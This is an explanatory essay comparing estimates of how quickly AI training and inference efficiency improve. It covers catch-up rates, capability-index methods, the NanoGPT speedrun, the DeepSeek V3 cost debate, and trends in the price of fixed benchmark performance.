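However, he doubted that the experiments could support such strong conclusions. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, and the first version of the paper extrapolated the results to 10²³, where the estimated gain exceeded 20,000-fold. Scale dependence might change over that range. Ho also pointed out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

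Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, was higher than either estimate: about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. One example is teaching a model to reason through a problem before answering. Ho found the implications of his guess hard to believe. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, so tenfold progress every year would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, and the two designs don't look different enough for that.

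### Catching up with an earlier model

The highest estimates come from a simpler method. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose a series of scores on a benchmark index. For each score, he found the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less compute than any before it. He used the slope of a line through those models to estimate how much the required compute fell each year. The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement of each score's reliability was about 60-fold.

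One critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were the main cause of these results. Meta and xAI were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods on these models with enormous amounts of compute. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a score, the next model with the same score will look like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

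The critic's broader complaint, that the results varied too much to be reliable, is harder to answer. The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The highest rate started from Grok 3, whose score range Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. The Epoch AI essay gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that fivefold monthly gain becomes 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

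Image recognition has the same problem. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. A target near the current record has a much shorter history of improvements than an easy one, so a single efficient model can determine the slope of the trend.

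Overall, Scher estimated that training algorithms improve 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Scher expected the compute needed to reach one particular index score to fall 20-fold over the next year, and the critic expected it to fall about 13-fold. They disagreed less about how fast developers catch up than about how much of that catch-up to call algorithmic progress.

Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The compute spent on the larger model usually isn't counted in the small model's total. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Reasoning models also score higher by using more compute when they answer, which measures of training compute don't include.

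### Estimates from a capability index

The index described earlier, which combines scores from many benchmarks, allows an estimate for the most capable models. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that a model's capability is

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. They then calculated b for every model and found that, among the most capable ones, it rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

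The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. Using k from the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold gain a year, while using k from Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. A lower k produces a faster estimate because if more compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the observed progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it.

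Their estimate also depends on which models count as the frontier. When they followed the models with the highest b, which are the most efficient but not necessarily the most capable, the central estimate rose to ninefold. For both figures, they assumed that gains are equal at every scale. They recognised that k might have changed over time but had too little data to test this.

### Speedruns at a fixed size

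Competitions to train a small model as fast as possible avoid many of these problems, because the organisers fix the target and publish every record. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed dataset using eight Nvidia H100 chips. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* counts 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

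In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach estimates that nearly all of this roughly 30-fold gain came from using fewer operations, and only about 10% from faster software. The gain averages 1.6-fold a year over the seven years since GPT-2, close to the 1.58-fold a year that experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply for models of about that scale.

The annual rate depends heavily on the choice of seven years. The records span only 22 months, and over that period the same gain is more than sixfold a year. Gundlach counts from 2019 because the first entry followed GPT-2's recipe, so contestants could begin by adding techniques that other researchers had developed since then. The seven-year period is the better guide to how fast the field's methods improve, because the 22-month rate reflects a group of enthusiasts optimising one small model, partly with ideas that already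 existed.

The gains were about the same size when contestants' methods were applied to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, so the speedrun shows little of the scale dependence found in the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most innovations since 2017 help equally at every scale. But even the larger model is tiny by current standards, and Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, expects that some of the tricks won't carry over to larger models. Others have carried over, such as the Muon optimiser, which began in the speedrun and is now widely used, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

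### What "algorithmic progress" includes

The speedrun holds the training text constant, but most other estimates count better data as algorithmic progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that their formula could not separate better data from better algorithms. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that compute doesn't explain, since much of it comes from cleaner, more targeted or AI-generated training text.

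In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran experiments to compare the gain from updating a model's design with the gain from updating its training text. They updated the design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, and the text from a 2019 collection of web pages to a heavily filtered one from 2025. Most of the gain came from the data, although they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

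Gundlach draws a different lesson from attempts to reproduce GPT-2, in which newer data and better use of it seem to have cut the required training by another factor of ten. That would raise the speedrun's rate from 1.6-fold to 2.2-fold a year. But part of the saving came from not repeating the same text many times, as OpenAI had done when training GPT-2. Gundlach suspects that better text alone reduced the required training only two- to fourfold. The evidence also comes from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, which the newer text may simply resemble more closely. Better data might account for a larger share of progress on specialised benchmarks than on loss.

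*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) divides the remainder further. Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer itself, have contributed less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. He roughly divides this 600-fold fall into sixfold from cheaper hardware, fivefold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware, and eightfold from better data. The yearly gain ranges from 1.1-fold to 1.9-fold, depending on which of the last three an analyst counts as algorithmic progress.

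Hardware-specific tuning can also lead to double counting. When a developer adds chips, communication between them often reduces the share of their capacity that training can use, and engineers may then restore it with better software. Byrnes suspects that estimates from inside AI companies, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's figure of about fourfold a year, include this recovered capacity as algorithmic progress even though the extra chips are already counted as growth in compute.

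### Choosing a rate

The estimates cover different periods, models and kinds of improvement:

| Source | What it measures | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Loss of a small model, with fixed data | 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss at the growing compute of notable models, compared with an LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of published models after pretraining | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
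| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark performance of the most capable models | Up to 2025 | 6-fold |
| Scher | Least compute needed to match an earlier benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

An analyst needs a catch-up rate to predict when a smaller developer could reproduce today's best model, and a rate measured among the most capable models to predict the next frontier model. The second rate should include post-training if the prediction is about benchmark scores. Loss-based estimates are better suited to judging pretraining methods. Efficiency estimates inferred from falling prices are about the cost of running models, not of training them.

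As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year but gives no rate for efficiency gains, so anyone predicting effective compute has to choose one.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold in a year, and an analyst judges from benchmark scores that effective compute has grown 30-fold. Efficiency must then have improved 30/4 = 7.5-fold. The unexplained factor is the observed growth in effective compute divided by the growth the baseline predicts.

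| Expected efficiency gain | Predicted growth in effective compute | Unexplained factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 2.5 |
| 8-fold | 32-fold | 0.94 |
| 20-fold | 80-fold | 0.38 |

If the expected gain is threefold, the year looks like a sharp acceleration. If it is eightfold, the year is almost exactly on trend, and if it is 20-fold, effective compute grew by less than half the expected amount. All three rates lie within Anson Ho's 80% interval.

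The stated uncertainty matters as much as the central estimate. Suppose the analyst expects a halving every eight months and raises an alarm when the efficiency gain falls outside the estimate's interval. The observed 7.5-fold gain would raise an alarm under the original interval, which has an upper limit of 6.3-fold, but not under the revised one, which has an upper limit of 64-fold. Even the wider interval describes uncertainty about an average over many years, and progress in any single year could vary more.

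The 30-fold figure is an estimate that depends on k. A rise of 0.57 units on the capability index corresponds to 30-fold growth in effective compute if k is 0.168, 17-fold with the Llama 2 value of k, and 117-fold with the Llama 3.1 value. Dividing by the fourfold growth in compute gives a possible efficiency gain of 4.4-fold to 29-fold.

Much of this uncertainty cancels out if the analyst uses the same k for the expected rate and the observed gain. With the Llama 2 value, the expected gain is fourfold and the observed gain is 4.4-fold, a ratio of about 1.1. With the Llama 3.1 value, the gains are 20-fold and 29-fold, a ratio of about 1.5. But if the analyst mixes the two values, the same benchmark scores and compute give a ratio of about 7 (Llama 2 for the expected gain, Llama 3.1 for the observed) or 0.2 (the reverse).

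## DeepSeek in January 2025: a surprise or an expected point on a cost trend

In January 2025, a public dispute arose over how fast AI costs should be expected to fall. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model close to the best American ones for $5.6 million, and technology shares fell sharply. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that the cost of a given capability was already falling about fourfold a year, which put DeepSeek's model roughly on trend. His claim holds only under some plausible estimates of what the American models cost.

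### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, GPUs that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Training took 2.788 million GPU hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

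This figure covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries and, according to the report, earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek also used an internal version of R1, its reasoning model, to generate some of V3's post-training data, and the cost table has no line for producing that version.

Some readers doubted that so little computation could produce such a good model. Epoch AI checked the figures by counting six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The reported hours then imply that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed. That is unimpressive, and Epoch AI's essay suggests that the puzzle is why the run cost so much. The check relies on DeepSeek's own token count, since outsiders can verify a model's size but not how much text it was trained on.

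R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained it from V3's base model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1 and 39.2% for V3. DeepSeek did not publish a cost for R1 until September 2025.

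### How markets and commentators read it

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The fall erased $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock-market history, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. The previous record was about $279 billion.

V3's cost had been public for a month by then. Shortly after V3's release, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that a model of frontier quality now cost less than $6 million to train. The cost figure alone therefore doesn't explain the timing of the public attention. Amodei thought R1 had set it off, partly because users could see R1's reasoning, while o1's was hidden.

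Commentators compared the $5.6 million with very different amounts. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, which would mean those models cost about $280 million each. Others compared it with the billions that American companies were spending. Nathan Lambert objected to treating the cost of the final training run as the price of a frontier model in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*.

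Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The $5 billion is about 900 times V3's cost, but that ratio compares a company's research and development for a whole year with a single training run.

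### Amodei's calculation

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure for the sake of argument but disputed the comparisons. He compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he said had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December, so he described V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older.

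The fourfold rate was a guess. In 2020, his team had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.68 a year. He thought progress had since sped up, and the older figure left out better hardware and more efficient use of it.

With costs falling fourfold a year, Amodei expected a model as good as Sonnet to cost a quarter to a third as much by January 2025. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, meaning that a model of V3's quality would have needed only half of Sonnet's budget. V3 could therefore cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet and still be on trend. Sonnet's cost, a few tens of millions of dollars, was probably less than eight times V3's $5.6 million, so he concluded that V3 was on trend "at best".

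### Which parts of V3 were new

DeepSeek had introduced some of V3's main ideas months earlier in its V2 model. V2 used multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model stores about earlier text, and mixture-of-experts layers with many small experts. In V3, each of these layers had 256 such experts, with eight active for any token, plus one more that was always active.

One newer idea was a way to balance work among the experts. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which could make the model's predictions worse. DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's chance of selection after every training step, lowering it for overused experts and raising it for underused ones.

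DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and reports being the first to show that this works for an extremely large model. A new schedule, DualPipe, let chips exchange data while computing. This was useful because H800s have slower links than the H100s available to American companies. Epoch AI estimates that, without such measures, communication between experts could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run.

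In DeepSeek's own tests, the new load balancing lowered the loss of a 229-billion-parameter model only slightly, from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte. The mixture-of-experts design as a whole probably mattered more, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates its gain in V3 at perhaps threefold. The 8-bit arithmetic and DualPipe made each operation cheaper without reducing the number of operations, so they count towards a trend in dollar cost but not one in training compute.

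Amodei called these innovations genuine and impressive. This is consistent with his argument, because innovations like these produce the trend of falling costs. V3 departed from the trend only if its gains were larger than those developers normally achieve in the same time.

### The test under different baselines

Amodei's expected saving of three to four times corresponds to 9 to 12 months of progress, which was Sonnet's age when he wrote. The gap between the two training runs was 7 to 10 months, so the expected ratio should be smaller:

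expected ratio = q × r^(t/12)

Here r is the yearly fall in cost, t is the gap in months, and q is the allowance for V3's lower quality. The ranges below run from 7 to 10 months.

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected ratio at equal quality (q = 1) | Expected ratio with Amodei's allowance (q = 2) | Sonnet cost that puts V3 on trend (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9 to 2.5 | 3.8 to 5.0 | $21–28 million |
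| 4-fold | 2.2 to 3.2 | 4.5 to 6.3 | $25–35 million |
| 10-fold | 3.8 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 13.6 | $43–76 million |

The observed ratio is the cost of the comparison model divided by V3's $5.576 million. With Amodei's allowance, the results are as follows.

| Cost of the comparison model | Observed ratio | Against 3-fold a year | Against 4-fold a year | Against 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 | Slightly behind | Behind | Behind |
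| $30 million | 5.4 | Slightly ahead | On trend | Behind |
| $40 million | 7.2 | Ahead | Slightly ahead | Slightly behind |
| $50 million | 9.0 | Ahead | Ahead | On trend |
| $100 million | 17.9 | Ahead | Ahead | Ahead |

If Sonnet cost $30 million, Amodei's claim fits almost perfectly, since a gap of 8.5 months gives an expected ratio of 5.3. But "a few" tens of millions could as easily mean $20 million, which would put V3 behind the trend, or $40 million, which would put it slightly ahead. The $100 million row uses a figure for GPT-4o published in *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). On that figure, V3 is ahead of even a tenfold yearly fall in cost. The popular claim of equal quality at a fiftieth of the cost would require costs to fall at least 100-fold a year.

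The quality allowance matters as much as the rate. Without it, V3 is ahead of a fourfold trend even if Sonnet cost only $20 million. Benchmark results are too mixed to settle how large the allowance should be. In DeepSeek's comparison with the October 2024 version of Sonnet, V3 scored higher on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems (90.2% to 78.3%). It scored lower on graduate-level science questions (59.1% to 65.0%) and on SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems (42.0% to 50.8%).

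The rental price DeepSeek assumed is also uncertain. Denain and Wu use a range of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU hour for similar calculations, which would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, it would have cost 3.6 to 7.2 times as much as V3, a range that extends both below and above a fourfold trend.

Amodei himself supplied the rate, the time gap, the allowance for quality and the rough cost of Sonnet. He also headed a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China. Epoch AI had no such stake, and its essay independently placed DeepSeek about six months behind the leading American companies in efficiency. That supports his view that V3 was not ahead of the best American methods, although it is also a rough judgement.

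### The comparison with Llama

Outsiders who wanted to compare V3's compute with a published figure usually chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Meta used 30.84 million GPU hours to train it, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. In DeepSeek's tests, the two base models had nearly the same loss on the Pile (0.542 bits per byte for Llama and 0.548 for V3), and V3 did better on most benchmarks.

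The two releases are only five months apart. Over that time, a fourfold yearly trend implies a 1.8-fold saving, and a tenfold yearly trend implies a 2.6-fold saving. V3's saving was far larger than either, which is the strongest evidence that V3 was a real anomaly.

However, Llama 3.1 405B is the model whose heavy use of compute distorted the catch-up estimates described earlier. It uses all its parameters for every token, while V3 uses about one in eighteen. A large saving over Llama shows that DeepSeek had much better methods than Meta, but not that its methods were better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Those companies had not published their methods or how much compute they used, so the public baseline came from a less efficient developer. V3 could therefore surprise outside observers without surprising people at the leading companies.

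### The cost trend and the expected leader

The public debate also merged expectations about how fast the cost of a given capability would fall with expectations about which companies or countries would reach that lower cost first. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), for example, opens with a "low-cost Chinese" model that could threaten American dominance.

Amodei thought V3 matched the first expectation but not the second. He considered its cost normal, but wrote that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate the expected reduction. He called this geopolitically significant. American export controls were supposed to limit China's access to advanced chips, so many people expected Chinese companies to lag further behind.

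The second surprise drew at least two responses. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by encouraging engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion, and so was not much more constrained than American companies. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that chip bans, not money, were the company's problem.

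The second expectation is much harder to test because hardly anyone had stated it as a number. An analyst would need an earlier forecast, with a margin of error, of how many months Chinese developers would trail American ones, and could then compare it with Amodei's 7 to 10 months or Epoch AI's six. DeepSeek also did not surprise everyone. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that it was not really news to people who followed the industry closely.

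The fall in Nvidia's shares doesn't help us tell the two apart either. Investors may have expected cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, or they may have worried about the American companies that buy most of them. Amodei found the fall baffling, because companies had always used efficiency gains to train better models rather than to buy fewer chips.

### Evidence from later in 2025 and 2026

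Later work has supported DeepSeek's account of the final run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for a model of V3's size and training data, close to the reported 2.8 million. The match confirms that the reported inputs are consistent with one another, but not that V3 performed unusually well for its compute.

In September 2025, a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 GPU hours. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million, assuming that DeepSeek generated about 65,000 answers for each training step, but the revised paper gives 512. The new figure leaves out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. OpenAI has not published a cost for o1, so nobody can calculate the same kind of ratio for R1.

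Final-run figures omit most of what some developers spend on research and development compute. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, V3's final run would correspond to $25–58 million of total compute spending. The comparison with Sonnet still holds as long as both figures cover only the final run.

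Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, for example through distillation. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than DeepSeek extracted. It is unclear whether V3 benefited from such data, and Amodei took no position. If it did, part of its cost advantage came from other companies' spending.

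In 2026, Anson Ho estimated that training efficiency improves 2-fold to 50-fold a year, an interval wide enough to fit nearly every account of DeepSeek. With Amodei's time gap and quality allowance, V3 would fall within that interval if Sonnet cost between $17 million and $290 million.

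## The falling price of a fixed level of capability

The DeepSeek dispute was hard to settle partly because American companies kept their training costs private. They do publish what they charge customers to run a model, so analysts can track the price of a fixed capability, meaning the price of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. But estimates of how fast that price falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

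### Finding the cheapest model at each date

Developers charge per million tokens, and they charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). As in Scher's catch-up estimates, an analyst lists each model that reached a chosen benchmark score at a lower price than any earlier model, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time. If the natural logarithm falls by s each year, the price falls by a factor of e^s each year.

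Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks in 2025. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, on which GPT-4 scored 33%. Six models in turn set the lowest price for that score:

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 |
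| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | $0.12 |

These prices are averages of input and output prices, with input weighted three times as heavily as output. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, while using only the first and last prices would give a fall of about 27-fold a year.

Across all the benchmarks and target scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. They fell slowest for a score of 68% on MMLU and fastest for 53% on GPQA Diamond. For 50% on GPQA Diamond, the fitted prices fall only about 47-fold a year, so raising the target by three points makes the rate almost 20 times as high. A model's score on this test typically has a standard error of three points.

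The 900-fold trend comes from four models released within seven months. The last and cheapest, Microsoft's Phi-4, scored exactly 53%. If it had scored one point lower, it would not have qualified. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would then have been the next models to lower the price, and the fitted rate would have been about 150-fold.

When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold. The researchers took this as a sign that prices had recently started falling faster, but they were less sure that the fastest trends would last.

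### Separating algorithms from hardware and competition

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive to run if it uses many more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues therefore calculated the cost of a whole benchmark run in *The Price of Progress* (2026, first released in November 2025). They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time. The prices came from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and covered April 2024 to November 2025. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

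Instead of fixing one score, they fitted an equation to all scores at once:

log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which changes more per percentage point near 0% or 100% than near 50%. β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a constant score.

The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. For these, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified figure is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from a slight rise to a 32-fold fall.

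With all models included, the three rates drop to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were optimising for something other than price, such as speed. The selection rule may also steepen the trend, since it removes expensive models released late but keeps those released early.

Prices can fall because hardware gets cheaper, because competition cuts profit margins, or because better algorithms need fewer operations. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Any company can host such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. For these models, the price of reaching a given score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on the mathematics problems.

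They then removed the effect of hardware by assuming that the same performance gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing by 1.43 leaves factors of 3.2 and 3.3, which they interpret as algorithmic efficiency improving about threefold a year. This rate is close to the best-known estimate for training, but it measures the operations needed to run a model.

The agreement between the two benchmarks offers limited reassurance because the 90% intervals are wide, running from about 1.5-fold to 7-fold or 8-fold. The implied effect of competition also differs widely, with the rate for all models 1.2 times the open-weight rate on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 times on the mathematics problems. Without the selection rule, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year among open-weight models, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone.

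Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch AI's: they account for the number of tokens used, they leave out 2023, and they include far more models. The first two explain little. When Epoch AI checked six of its trends against the cost of whole evaluations, the largest difference was 200-fold instead of 400-fold. It also found that prices fell faster after January 2024, so leaving out 2023 should have raised the rate. The larger sample is a more likely explanation, unless the decline in prices slowed during 2025.

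Both studies found that prices fell faster at higher scores. In *The Price of Progress*, prices fell 31-fold per year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold per year in the lowest. An analyst who raises the target score as models improve could therefore see the price decline accelerate even if the price of each score kept falling at its own constant rate.

### Cost per task and the launch discount on Gemini 4 Argon

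In September 2026, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimated that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, or 47% a quarter. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at each date, as Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

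*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the report's most striking example. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with a model in OpenAI's o3 series cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The average trend, a 13-fold fall each year, would predict a 47-fold fall over 18 months, so the fall in this example was about 15 times larger.

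Comparing models by cost per task can give a very different result from comparing them by price per token. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) links to a test of Solar Mini 4, which costs about five times as much per task as GPT-6 Luna at similar token prices. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote an average of 62,000 tokens per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote 27,000 and got the same score on Artificial Analysis' capability index.

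Google launched Argon for selected users at half price, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis measured its cost per task at $1.99 with the discount and $3.98 without it, compared with $3.26 for Astra.

To compare these figures with a trend, suppose Astra came out one month before Argon. (Epoch AI's newsletter was already covering Astra on 12 September, and the Argon test appeared on 30 September.) If the price falls 13-fold a year, it should fall by a factor of 13^(1/12), or 1.24, in a month, from $3.26 to $2.63. The table also shows a slower and a faster trend.

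| Expected yearly fall | Expected cost after one month | Argon at $1.99 | Argon at $3.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $2.97 | 33% below | 34% above |
| 13-fold | $2.63 | 24% below | 51% above |
| 50-fold | $2.35 | 15% below | 69% above |

Whichever rate the analyst chooses, Argon is cheaper than expected with the discount and more expensive than expected without it. If prices normally fall 13-fold a year, halving the price equals about 3.2 months of decline, so an alarm could go off when Google starts the discount and again when it ends.

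The choice of target score also matters. GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point less than Argon and Astra, and Argon's discounted cost was 2.7 times Sol's, so Sol cost about $0.74. An analyst tracking the lowest cost of reaching Sol's score would therefore use Sol's cost, whether or not Argon was discounted.

Neither of Argon's prices shows what Google spends to run the model, and that spending presumably did not double or halve with the discount. Epoch AI thought that lower profit margins might explain part of the fall in prices but found no clear evidence that they did. Large customers also negotiate private discounts, so a list price may be well above what they pay.

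### Old models, new models and leaked test questions

Most of the decline comes from new models, because developers rarely change the price of existing ones. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch easily between developers' models. They found that the price of a given level of quality fell about 70% (3.3-fold) a year, while the posted prices of models already on sale, weighted by use, did not fall.

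Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a hedonic index, the method statisticians use to adjust computer prices for quality. The method estimates how price varies with capability, then how much prices change each month at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. An index that followed the prices of individual models fell only 7% a year.

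Zhu's rate is so low partly because the index covers all models on sale, not just the cheapest at each level. But even the lowest price per token fell only 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 57% a year among the top quarter. These prices do not reflect changes in the number of tokens used per task, and Zhu had too little data on token use to test the 13-fold estimate.

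Leaked test questions can exaggerate the decline in price. A cheap new model that saw a benchmark's questions during training can match an older model's score without having the ability the score is supposed to measure. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Six behaved differently for models released in different years, a pattern consistent with leaked questions.

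Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the distances between them. In one version of the index, the yearly price decline shrank from 59% to 32%. In Zhu's main version, which allows for more uncertainty in capability, it shrank from 40% to 29%, a change that could be due to chance.

Zhu also corrected a false acceleration in the price decline. The paper's first version reported that prices fell about 52% a year, using data up to August 2026. August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and the two sources listed different models. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Ending the data in July lowered the estimated decline to 40% a year.

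| Source | What it measures | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Price per token across all models on sale | 2025–2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted price on OpenRouter | 2024–2026 | 3.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run | 2024–2025 | 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a benchmark score | 2023–2026 | 13-fold |
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token at a benchmark score | 2021–2025 | 9- to 900-fold |

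### Why the best models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as a fixed level of capability got cheaper. Newer models were larger or wrote much longer reasoning before answering. In an extreme case from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

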